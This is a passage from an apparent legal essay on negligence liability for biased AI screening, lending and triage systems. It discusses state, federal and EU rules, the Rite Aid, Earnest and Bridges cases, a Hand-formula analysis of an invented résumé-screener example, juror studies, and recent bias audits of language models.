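The California Civil Rights Council's regulations on automated decisions in employment were due to take effect on October 1, 2025, according to its *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). A clause quoted in Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace* makes anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim or defense, but the regulations do not require employers to test. A court can consider "the quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of the effort, its results, and how the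 employer responded to them.

Judges and juries would probably reason about breach in much the same way. Suppose the employer in the running example tested its screener in 2024, replaced the underlying language model in 2026 and never tested again. The old test would count for little because it was not recent and did not cover the current system. If the employer had tested the new model, found the nine-point gap and done nothing, the test might hurt its case. But the clause also allows a court to hold the absence of testing against an employer, so choosing not to test also carries a risk.

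California's regulations require employers to keep data from their automated systems for at least four years, according to Akin's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025). A claimant may therefore be able to reconstruct the selection rates even if the employer never calculated them. Civil Rights Council members stressed that the regulations adapt the state's existing employment discrimination statute and create no new law, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025). They left the legislature to decide how much liability developers should bear.

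California also has privacy rules on automated decisions, which start on January 1, 2027 and cover businesses above certain size or data thresholds. They apply only when a system makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, businesses must generally offer people either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human. A business can avoid that requirement for a hiring tool that only assesses applicants' ability to do the job, but the tool must work for that purpose and not unlawfully discriminate, both of which would be hard to show without testing.

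The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class. A disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and firms have 60 days to cure a violation. A firm also has a defense if it discovers the violation through its own testing or substantially follows a recognized risk framework.

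A Texas employer who carelessly buys a biased screening tool therefore faces little risk of liability under this act. The employer could still face a disparate-impact claim under Title VII or the state's employment discrimination law, neither of which the act repealed. California and Texas set different standards, but a multistate employer can satisfy both by testing its tools for bias, since Texas does not penalize testing.

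### What was missing in three cases

Official findings about particular systems are often more informative than general duties because they identify precautions that someone failed to take. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC's complaint, false matches led employees to follow customers, search them, order them to leave or accuse them in front of others. False matches were more likely at stores in mainly Black and Asian neighborhoods than at those in mainly white ones.

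The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to:

- consider the risks of misidentification, including higher risks for some groups by race or sex;
- test the system's accuracy, or ask the vendor about it, before using it;
- keep low-quality images out of the database;
- track false matches after launch;
- train employees adequately and warn them that the system could be wrong.

None of these precautions required new research or access to the inside of the model. The FTC brought the case under its power to stop unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test resembles negligence, though it doesn't require a private claimant. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. If it later adopts a similar system, it must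 test the system before use and at least annually, including for differences between groups, and stop using it if it can't control the risks.

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over comparable allegations about a lending model. Earnest's model for refinancing decisions had used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, which the attorney general alleged disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest had also automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. According to the attorney general, Earnest's central failing was that it hadn't tested its models for disparate impact. The state also objected to training a model on discretionary human decisions and to letting underwriters bypass it without enough oversight. Earnest agreed to set up an AI governance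 system with written policies, regular testing and reports to the state.

The college default rate is a good example of a foreseeable proxy. It describes a college's former students rather than the applicant, and American colleges differ greatly in racial makeup. A lender could have suspected a problem without sophisticated tools. But Rite Aid and Earnest both settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true or the omissions unreasonable.

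The Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled on *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* in August 2020. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition to compare faces in crowds with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the practice on several grounds, including the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

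The court held that the police had breached this duty because they never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer kept details of its training data confidential. The judges thought this might be commercially understandable, but it did not relieve the police of a duty they could not delegate. An officer checked each match before anyone acted on it, but the court held that this was not enough because people also make mistakes. The judges hoped that forces using such technology in future would want to be satisfied that "everything reasonable which could be done had been done" to prevent bias.

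Bridges won this point without proving that the software was biased. In a negligence claim he would have had to prove an injury, and the equality duty binds only public bodies and others carrying out public functions. The decision is therefore less useful for negligence, but it supports the argument that a deployer who can't get information from a vendor must either check the system another way or not use it.

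### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While these authorities were faulting firms for not measuring group effects, the US government was abandoning most of its own enforcement against such effects. In April 2025, President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The EEOC then moved to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers federally funded programs.

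HHS did the same in July 2026. It argued that the old provisions went beyond Title VI's ban on intentional discrimination and that they encouraged funding recipients to balance outcomes by race. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. According to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of aging services, HHS issued the rule without notice and comment, and it took effect immediately.

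If a federal agency stops enforcing disparate-impact rules, whether private claimants can still sue depends on the statute. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that they cannot sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, so once an agency repeals its regulation, no one can bring claims under it. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII itself, so a rejected job applicant can still sue even if the EEOC stops pursuing such cases.

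The HHS rule on decision tools may be less affected by this retreat than it seems, because its duties to identify and mitigate risks apply to tools that take race or another protected trait as an input. Treating two patients differently because one is Black is arguably disparate treatment. Enforcement over a neutral-looking tool with unequal effects now seems much less likely, at least for race or national origin.

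Credit law is less settled. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending but does not mention disparate impact. For decades, regulators recognized it through Regulation B, which implements the act. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B to remove disparate-impact liability, and the amendment faces a legal challenge. Even if the amendment survives, a borrower can still argue that the act itself covers disparate impact, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. States can also use their own consumer protection laws, as Massachusetts partly did against Earnest.

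For a firm deciding how much testing to do, the retreat lowers the chance of a federal investigation. It does not change the likelihood or severity of harm to applicants, which are the factors that matter in a negligence case. A firm could reasonably argue that official guidance has become confusing, but it would have more trouble arguing that nobody had warned it about biased models.

### European rules

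The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the data used to develop "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers must use training and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. They may process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, if they can't otherwise detect and correct bias. The EU has postponed these duties for hiring, lending and similar uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

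The act lets authorities fine developers but doesn't give injured people a right to compensation. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped them sue by letting courts presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's breach of a duty of care caused the AI system's harmful output, once the claimant had proved the breach. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software sold from December 9, 2026, but discrimination alone doesn't create liability under it. A rejected applicant in Europe therefore has to rely mainly on equality, data protection and national tort law.

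### The steps that recur

None of these laws and decisions sets a maximum gap between groups, and most of them concern procedure. They differ in who must act and whether anyone can enforce the duty, but several precautions appear repeatedly:

- **Find out what the system is and what goes into it.** The HHS guidance suggests asking vendors about inputs. Both Colorado statutes require developers to supply information, and *Bridges* shows that a vendor's refusal is no excuse for a public body.
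- **Test for differences between groups before use.** Regulators faulted Rite Aid and Earnest for inadequate testing, and California courts can count its absence against an employer.
- **Keep checking after launch.** Colorado's repealed law required annual reviews, and the Rite Aid settlement requires annual tests of any future system.
- **Respond to what the tests show.** HHS requires reasonable mitigation, California makes the employer's response relevant evidence, and the EU will require measures against bias in the data.
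- **Train people and give them authority to overrule the system.** This appears in the HHS guidance and Colorado's new law, though *Bridges* treats human review as no substitute for checking the software.
- **Tell people about the system and let them challenge the result.** Both Colorado statutes require this, and California's privacy rules usually require an opt-out or an appeal.
- **Keep records.** Colorado requires three years and California's employment rules require four.

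## How does the cost-benefit test apply to bias mitigation?

Laws that call for testing and mitigation rarely specify how much of either is enough. The best-known American answer comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit decision about a sunken barge.

On January 4, 1944, two men from a tug adjusted the lines holding a row of barges to a pier in New York Harbor. The lines failed, and six barges drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in one barge, the *Anna C*. Nearby tugs with pumps could have saved it, but its attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and the barge sank with its cargo. The court had to decide whether the owner was partly at fault for leaving the barge unattended.

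Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability (P) that the barge would break away, the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss), and the burden (B) of adequate precautions. Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. The risk was high because tugs were constantly moving barges around a crowded wartime harbor. Even in this original case, the burden included something other than money, since Hand wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, unless there was an excuse for the absence. It left open whether a barge needed one at night.

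Scholars usually apply the formula to one precaution at a time. Jaeger explains in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* that the burden is then the cost of the precaution the defendant omitted, and P is the increase in the probability of harm without it. This marginal form compares the cost of each further precaution with the further loss it would avoid. Jaeger cites a 1988 case in which a bank verified the signatures on only a small random sample of checks. The bank won because examining every check would have cost about $125,000 more a year and prevented few if any forgeries.

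### Two precautions for the résumé screener

In the running example, assume that the two groups are equally qualified and that the screener's whole nine-point gap is unjustified, so 1,800 people a year lose an interview because of it. Assume also that an interview gives an applicant a 10% chance of a job worth $10,000 more than the applicant's alternative. Each lost interview then costs $1,000 on average, each percentage point costs $200,000 a year, and the whole gap costs $1.8 million a year. These amounts and those in the table are invented.

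Precaution A might be retraining the model without the inputs that act as proxies. Precaution B might be paying experts to correct old performance ratings. The benefit of Precaution B is what it adds once Precaution A is in place.

| | Yearly cost | Points closed | Interviews gained | Loss avoided at $1,000 each | Loss avoided at $3,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution A | $200,000 | 3 | 600 | $600,000 | $1,800,000 |
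| Precaution B, after A | $250,000 | 0.5 | 100 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Both together | $450,000 | 3.5 | 700 | $700,000 | $2,100,000 |

At $1,000 per interview, Precaution A avoids three dollars of loss for every dollar spent, so an employer that omits it is negligent under the formula. Precaution B avoids only 40 cents per dollar, so the employer may omit it. Combining the figures for the two precautions is misleading. A claimant's lawyer could truthfully tell a jury that together they cost $450,000 and would have avoided $700,000 of loss, but Precaution A accounts for $600,000 of that benefit.

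If an interview is valued at $3,000, the formula also requires Precaution B, which breaks even at $2,500. Precaution A passes at any value above about $333, so a dispute over the value of an interview could easily change whether Precaution B is required but is unlikely to affect Precaution A.

An employer that takes only Precaution A still has a six-point gap, and 1,200 people a year still lose an interview. Those people would have no good negligence claim, though they might have a disparate-impact claim. The screener would just pass the four-fifths rule, at 24% against 30%, but only by coincidence. If Precaution A closed only two points of the gap, the screener would fail the rule even though the precaution would still be worth twice its cost.

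The answer also depends on who pays and how long the precaution works. Suppose a developer sells the screener to ten similar employers and can build Precaution B into the product for $250,000 a year. The precaution would then avoid $1 million in harm a year, so the formula would require it of the developer even though it would not require any single employer to buy it. Similarly, if the $250,000 were a one-time cost for one employer and the precaution worked for three years, it would avoid $300,000 in harm.

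Measuring the gap is also a precaution. Suppose an employer has never compared selection rates, and a comparison would cost $10,000 and have a one-in-four chance of revealing a gap that Precaution A would reduce. Precaution A is worth $400,000 more than it costs, so the comparison is worth about $100,000. An employer will therefore find it much harder to defend never measuring the gap than to defend not removing the last half point. It is more difficult to decide how many further searches to run, because the employer must choose before it knows what the next one will find.

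### What a lost interview is worth

The $1,000 covers only the lost chance of a better job. Being turned away because of race or sex is also an insult, and when people learn that a company rejects applicants like them, some will stop applying. Jaeger notes that the formula gives a definite answer only if burden and loss are on a common scale, for which scholars usually choose dollars. A court could avoid putting an exact price on dignity by working backward from the break-even value. Precaution B is worth its cost if the insult and the wider harm to the group add more than $1,500 to the harm from each lost interview, which a jury could sensibly debate. Title VII offers little guidance because its caps on compensatory and punitive damages, which range from $50,000 to $300,000 per claimant depending on the employer's size, are maximums for intentional discrimination.

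Whether these harms belong in the calculation is also unsettled. In the economic version of the formula, the loss is the expected harm to society, which would include them. But courts often refuse to compensate emotional distress or pure economic loss, and a judge might find it odd to call a firm negligent for failing to prevent harm it would not have to compensate.

Past earnings are a poor basis for estimating the loss. If the protected group earns 20% less for the same work, a lost interview would be valued at $800 instead of $1,000, and employers would have less reason to protect the group because other employers had already underpaid it.

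The number of interviews may also be fixed, in which case each additional interview for the protected group is one fewer for somebody else. The formula adds up everyone's gains and losses, so on a strict economic reading the $1,000 cancels out, leaving only the insult, the harm to the group and any improvement in hiring. The running example avoids this problem by assuming that the employer adds interviews and includes them in the cost of each precaution. Where the number is fixed, one can reply that a person who got an interview only because the screener underrated someone else had no claim to it. That reply rests on fairness, and I see no way to derive it from economics.

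The gap costs the 20,000 applicants an average of $90 each, and Precaution B would save them an average of $5 each. Under the economic version of the formula, many small losses count as much as one large loss of the same total. In Jaeger's illustration, spending $500 to prevent losses of $499 is wasteful whether one person would lose the $499 or 499 people would lose a dollar each. A firm that considers only the lawsuits it expects will underestimate the loss, since few people sue over $1,000.

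Kantian legal theorists, who hold that nobody may use another person merely as a means, reject this adding up. They consider conduct unreasonable if it imposes a significant risk on people who haven't agreed to it. The strongest versions of this view ignore the cost of prevention, and Jaeger reports that Ernest Weinrib reads English negligence law in roughly this way. A nine-point higher chance of losing an interview looks significant, so on this view the employer couldn't excuse itself by showing that Precaution B was expensive. But a rule that ignores cost is hard to apply to bias, because the measures of fairness conflict. When closing one gap opens another, every available screener imposes a risk on somebody, and the employer needs some way to compare those risks.

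### What mitigation costs other people

The burden of a precaution includes forgone benefits as well as direct expenses. If mitigation makes a screener less accurate, the wasted interviews and worse hires count toward the burden. Suppose the accuracy lost under Precaution A costs the employer $150,000 a year, on top of $200,000 in direct expenses. The full cost is $350,000, still well below the $600,000 it avoids. The precaution would fail the test only if the lost accuracy cost more than $400,000. The actual cost of mitigation varies with the method and the data.

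According to Jaeger, scholars disagree about whether the burden means the defendant's own costs or everyone's. The choice matters when the defendant is a developer, because less accurate screening mostly hurts the employers that are its customers. If a court ignored their costs, it could find the developer negligent for omitting a change that would have hurt employers more than it helped applicants. Counting everyone's costs seems the better rule, since the formula already counts losses to people outside the contract.

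Bias mitigation can lower a model's measured accuracy without making its decisions worse. If managers underrate the protected group, a corrected model will score as less accurate when tested against their ratings, even if the employer is hiring better people. An employer that refuses mitigation on grounds of accuracy should have to show that its measure of accuracy is sound.

### Looser versions of the test

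The *Restatement (Third)* names the same three factors as Hand but doesn't require anyone to multiply them. This leaves more room for dignity and other things that aren't measured in dollars, but gives less definite answers. Jaeger thinks the Restatement largely adopts the Hand formula, and reports complaints that it greatly overstates the role of cost-benefit analysis in real cases. The Restatement passage comes from a volume on physical and emotional harm, so it is weaker authority where the only injury is a lost job.

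The unfairness test in section 5(n) of the FTC Act, which the FTC applied to Rite Aid, also weighs injury against benefits. Under the agency's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can count as substantial injury. The statement ordinarily excludes emotional harm, so harm to dignity counts for less than it might with a jury.

The result of the cost-benefit test depends heavily on how the agency describes the practice. If a lender's practice is "using a credit model", the benefits of faster and cheaper loans may easily outweigh the harm from a gap between groups. If the practice is "using a credit model without a cheap correction", the main benefit is the money saved by omitting the correction, and the result is much the same as under the marginal Hand formula.

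### How jurors treat the calculation

Jurors usually decide whether a defendant took reasonable care, and judges give them little instruction on how to decide. Experiments suggest that many jurors would depart from Hand's formula.

Jaeger gave 1,046 people short written cases that stated the cost of a precaution, the probability of harm without it and the size of the loss. They rated the defendant's negligence on an eight-point scale. In the first experiment, a farmer saved money by using a method that might cause a landslide and destroy a neighbor's barn. Participants rated the farmer more negligent when the safer method was cheap, as the formula predicts. But they also gave higher ratings when a landslide was more likely, whether or not the safer method was worth its cost. When the farmer would have had to spend $100,000 to avoid a 20% chance of destroying a $4,000 barn, 44% of participants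 still found negligence. In the fifth experiment, Jaeger told participants which method cost-benefit analysis favored, and probability still had an independent effect on their ratings.

The third experiment is the most worrying for AI firms because the defendant was a company, which ran a cricket club and had not put up netting to protect people in the park next door. The ratings did not differ significantly whether the netting cost $4 or $14,400, although cost had mattered in the same case with an individual defendant. Jaeger cautions that this result could be due to chance, but earlier research also found that people hold companies to a higher standard. An employer that stops after Precaution A can't assume that a jury will excuse it for omitting Precaution B.

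A company that writes down its cost-benefit calculation may fare worse in court. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) ran an experiment with almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They awarded punitive damages more often against companies that had systematically weighed risk against cost. They also awarded more if the company had placed a higher value on safety, because they used its figure as an anchor. By analogy, an employer that valued a lost interview at $3,000 might pay more in damages than one that valued it at $1,000. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun found the result unsurprising after the controversy over the Pinto, a car for which Ford had rejected an $11 safety change on cost-benefit grounds. In later experiments, Viscusi (2002) found that the size of awards varied with how the company's analysis was presented at trial.

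These experiments concerned accidents. Jurors may object less to putting a price on a lost interview than on a life, or more if most of the people who lose interviews are of one race. Avoiding analysis is still a poor response, since regulators have faulted firms for failing to measure. A record that compares several corrections by their effects on applicants and explains why the last one achieved too little should be easier to defend than a memo that only compares costs with likely legal bills.

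Jurors also assess a risk after it has caused harm. Hastie and Viscusi, in *What Juries Can't Do Well*, described a railroad with a defective track to 277 mock jurors and 95 state judges. Some participants decided in advance whether the railroad must stop running trains until it improved the track. Others were told of an accident and decided whether the railroad should pay punitive damages. Among the mock jurors, 33% ruled against the railroad in advance and 67% afterward. The judges' figures were 15% and 25%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Exxon paid for part of the research, and the judges were all attending a law and economics program, so they may have been unusually comfortable with cost-benefit reasoning. A firm can best protect itself against hindsight with a dated test that shows what it knew at the time.

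Jurors may find biased screening easier to assess than some other risks. Viscusi found in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that jurors' errors were particularly large for unlikely but very costly accidents, whereas biased screening causes frequent and fairly small losses.

### Should beating human deciders be a defense?

A numerical benchmark would spare jurors much of this work. *Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes that courts treat an AI system as negligent if its injury rate exceeds the combined rate for all actors, human and AI, engaged in the same type of conduct. Diamantis thinks that comparing AI only with people would set the bar too low, because AI should outperform them at many tasks, and that many fields have too few AI systems to compare them only with one another. The standard would rise as AI improved and spread.

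The main example in *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, a 2024 Corporate Crime Reporter interview, is self-driving cars, but Diamantis also listed discriminatory hiring among the harms of AI. The benchmark would be a complete defense, so a firm whose system had a better record than the baseline would owe nothing, even if the system killed someone.

Suppose human recruiters produce a 12-point gap, AI screeners produce an average gap of eight points, and each group handles half of all applications. The combined gap is ten points. The employer's screener, with a nine-point gap, would pass because it falls below the combined gap. Negligence law would then give the employer no reason to spend $200,000 on Precaution A, even though the precaution would save applicants $600,000. If AI later handled 90% of applications, the combined gap would fall to 8.4 points and the same screener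 would fail.

The benchmark can also be stricter than the Hand formula. A screener might save an employer $1 million a year in recruiters' time but produce a gap half a point wider than the benchmark. If the difference costs applicants $100,000, the formula would permit a screener that Diamantis's standard would prohibit.

Bias is harder to count than crashes. A gap in selection rates between groups depends on who applied, and whether it counts as an injury depends on the measure of fairness and the employer's reasons. An employer that never recorded its recruiters' decisions by group can't compare the model's gap with theirs. Average error rates can also hide whether the errors fall repeatedly on the same people. Recruiters have different prejudices, so an applicant rejected by one may impress the next, but if many employers buy the same screening model, it may reject the same applicant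 at all of them.

A fixed benchmark is attractive mainly because a firm with good data could know in advance whether it was safe from liability. Diamantis also worries that strict liability would discourage useful AI. The marginal Hand formula already addresses much of that concern, because a firm that replaces biased recruiters with a less biased screener is liable only if it omitted a precaution worth its cost.

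Courts should therefore admit the comparison with humans as evidence, but not as a complete defense. It helps show whether the employer should have used the screener at all. If the alternative is recruiters with a 12-point gap, switching the screener off would cost applicants another $600,000 a year, so keeping it on is hardly careless. But the comparison has no bearing on whether the employer should have added Precaution A, which it could have done while keeping the screener. Disparate-impact law takes a similar approach, because an employer that has replaced a worse practice must still justify the new one and can still lose if a less discriminatory alternative was available.

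## Which biases should a developer foresee?

The probability in the Hand formula is the one a reasonable firm would have estimated before the harm happened. If a developer that omitted Precaution A argues that nobody could have predicted a nine-point gap, the argument succeeds only if the general kind of harm was unforeseeable. A claimant doesn't have to show that the developer could have predicted how the harm would come about.

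### Kinds of harm and their causes

According to *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020), courts in negligence cases ask whether the defendant could have foreseen this type of claimant, this risk or this category of harm, depending on the element in dispute. AI rarely changes the answer, because even its surprising outputs are usually of a predictable kind. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its moves was so strange that an expert took it for a mistake, but it was still a move in Go. A bomb threat to avoid defeat would have been a different kind of surprise. Similarly, misdiagnosis is the expected harm from a faulty diagnostic tool.

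The developer of a résumé screener might never guess that it would mark down suitable applicants for having captained a netball team. But anyone who trains a model on the résumés of a mostly male workforce could predict that it might disadvantage women, even without knowing how.

Whether a bias counts as foreseeable can depend on how broadly a court describes the harm. Every bias would be foreseeable if the harm were described as treating somebody unfairly, since any selection method might do that. A description as narrow as netball captains losing interviews at one particular warehouse would excuse every developer, because nobody could foresee it. A sensible description names a trait and a type of decision, such as women losing interviews, because a developer can test for that.

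*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The manufacturer chooses the distribution of rolls but not any particular roll, and its responsibility depends on what it knew or should have known about the distribution's risks. The comparison suits bias well because a selection-rate gap is a property of many decisions taken together.

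### Are an opaque model's errors foreseeable?

Selbst nevertheless argues that AI errors are unforeseeable in practice, at least for the people who use the tools. Doctors use diagnostic AI partly because it finds patterns that they can't. When the AI and the doctor disagree, the doctor may have no reasonable way to tell which is right. If it was reasonable to use the tool at all, a court must hold the doctor liable either for every error, which amounts to strict liability, or for none. Selbst doubts that courts would choose strict liability.

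Making a model easier to interpret only sometimes helps people spot its mistakes. For example, a hospital model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk of dying, probably because they sought help sooner and received emergency treatment. Doctors could see that the link made no medical sense. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, the doctors wouldn't have known whether to believe it.

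Páez replies that by 2021 researchers had documented so much bias in hiring systems that discrimination had become "foreseeable by default", and would become unforeseeable only after an employer had taken precautions. An applicant would only have to show that the employer took none. The burden of proof would otherwise fall on the employer, which would have to present evidence of its efforts to avoid bias. Páez limits the argument to employers that build their own models, but it applies at least as well to a developer that builds one for many employers.

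These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Selbst is concerned with a user who faces one decision and Páez with whoever trains the model. A recruiter can't tell from one rejected résumé whether the screener made a mistake, but the developer can run thousands of résumés through it and compare the results by group, without understanding why it selected any of them.

In one of Selbst's examples, a diagnostic tool is slightly better than doctors at detecting a condition in women and much better at detecting it in men, but the manufacturer tested only its overall accuracy. A doctor who relies on the tool and misses the condition in a woman probably isn't negligent. But the manufacturer could easily have foreseen a difference between the sexes, since clinical trials have often included too few women. The manufacturer has a better defense, which Selbst also raises, that negligence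 law imposes no duty to distribute a tool's benefits fairly. That defense would apply even if the manufacturer had known about the difference.

Páez's position also has weaknesses. It depends on the claim that most hiring algorithms discriminate, which a collection of well-known failures can't establish. But a bias can be foreseeable even if most hiring algorithms don't have it. In the earlier example, a one-in-four chance of finding a gap was enough to justify spending $10,000 to look for it.

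Precautions do not make harm unforeseeable either, and a test that reveals a gap makes the harm easier to foresee. If a developer tested properly and made every correction worth its cost, a court should excuse the developer because it took reasonable care, whether or not it could foresee the remaining harm. Páez also writes at one point that the employer must show it took "every possible measure", which would include Precaution B and much else that the Hand formula would not require.

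The strongest argument for reversing the burden of proof is that the developer or employer holds the evidence. Hilbert similarly proposes that if an opaque system causes harm of a foreseeable kind, courts should presume that the system was defective unless the company proves that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Both proposals would change the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove breach.

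### What earlier failures taught developers

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, predates the current generation of language models but is particularly relevant to what developers should know. It tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The programs were right about 88% to 94% of the time overall, but their error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

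In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care. Hilbert writes that tools of this kind affect roughly 200 million Americans a year. The algorithm used a patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so at any given score the Black patients were sicker. Obermeyer's team calculated that correcting this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

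After these studies, a developer can't plausibly claim that nobody could have known to report accuracy by group, or to check whether what a model predicts is a fair substitute for what matters. A screener that predicts managers' ratings has much the same problem as an algorithm that predicts costs.

### Recent audits disagree

The evidence on language models is less consistent. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favored white names by 2.12 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in an earlier field experiment on large American employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favored white names. Nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those results were no longer significant after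 correction for multiple tests. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex bias favored women, by up to 5.8 points.

Even the smaller of these gaps, 2.12 percentage points, would mean 424 lost interviews a year among the running example's 20,000 applicants.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) also found a preference for women in nearly all of the 22 models it tested across 70 professions. But the direction of the bias can depend on what the model is asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women and rated them as better qualified, yet recommended paying them less. Title VII protects men and white applicants too, so a developer who tests only for historically familiar biases could miss bias against them.

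Two recent audits found little or no bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés and found little or no bias associated with names that suggested race, ethnicity or Indian caste.

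These results are good news for developers, but a particular product could still be biased. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts and signaled race and sex only through names, and more detailed prompts can produce different behavior. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added realistic details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favor of Black and female candidates. Those models were older, so newer ones may do better, but a developer should test with the prompts its customers use.

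A badly designed test can also show a bias that isn't there. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine models compare résumés in pairs. When the models had to pick a winner, the apparent selection ratio between ethnic groups was 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. But the models had mostly been choosing whichever résumé came first, and the disparity vanished when ties were allowed.

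In lending, the direction of bias can be hard to guess. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studied 79,251 loans made through an American online platform that used a conventional underwriting model. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for the other racial groups. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. Because the platform withheld its risk scores, the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs. It overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk, so the bias was against women but in favor of Black borrowers.

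The results of medical bias tests vary with how the tests present the patient. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment in which nine models assessed 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different social descriptions. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labeled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. Vohra and Ravikiran used names instead and found no significant effect in triage, but a name is a much weaker signal than a label, and their triage test was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

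A developer can therefore foresee that its model may treat groups differently, even without knowing which group it will disadvantage, and that is enough to require a measurement. Good results should still count in the developer's favor. If repeated, realistic tests reduced the chance of finding a gap from one in four to one in 50, the employer's $10,000 comparison would be worth only about $8,000. A developer that serves many employers would have more reason to keep testing.

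### Age, disability, proxies and combined traits

Researchers have studied race and sex much more than age and disability. Some age bias is easy to foresee. Hilbert cites a 2020 hiring system that automatically rejected women over 54 and men over 59. This is closer to intentional discrimination than to carelessness. Páez discusses a less obvious case, the claim in a complaint against HireVue that video-game assessments put older candidates at a disadvantage.

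*The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025) reports that language models consistently preferred candidates who said they had no disability over otherwise identical candidates who disclosed one or declined to say. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) calls disability bias underexamined. The harm is foreseeable despite the shortage of studies, especially since employment law has protected disabled applicants for decades. Testing for it is hard because employers often don't know which applicants are disabled, and disabilities differ greatly from one another.

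A developer should foresee that proxies for traits such as ethnicity and sex will survive anonymization. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, created 4,100 anonymized résumés for jobs in Singapore, varying only languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities. Models could identify the intended ethnicity and sex almost perfectly, and they tended to favor markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Chen and Xiao kept the listed languages identical, and the models they tested still identified the intended background about 76% of the time. But any common difference in suitability scores between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100. A developer therefore has to measure a model's decisions to learn whether proxies do any harm.

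Testing one trait at a time can hide a gap, and *Gender Shades* had already shown why combinations of traits matter. Suppose a screener assesses four equally large groups and advances 20% of Black women and white men, and 30% of Black men and white women. Its selection rate is 25% for each race and each sex, but Black women's rate is ten points below white women's. Real examples are less tidy, but Roy and colleagues cite a large experiment in which models gave higher scores to female names and lower scores to Black men's names.

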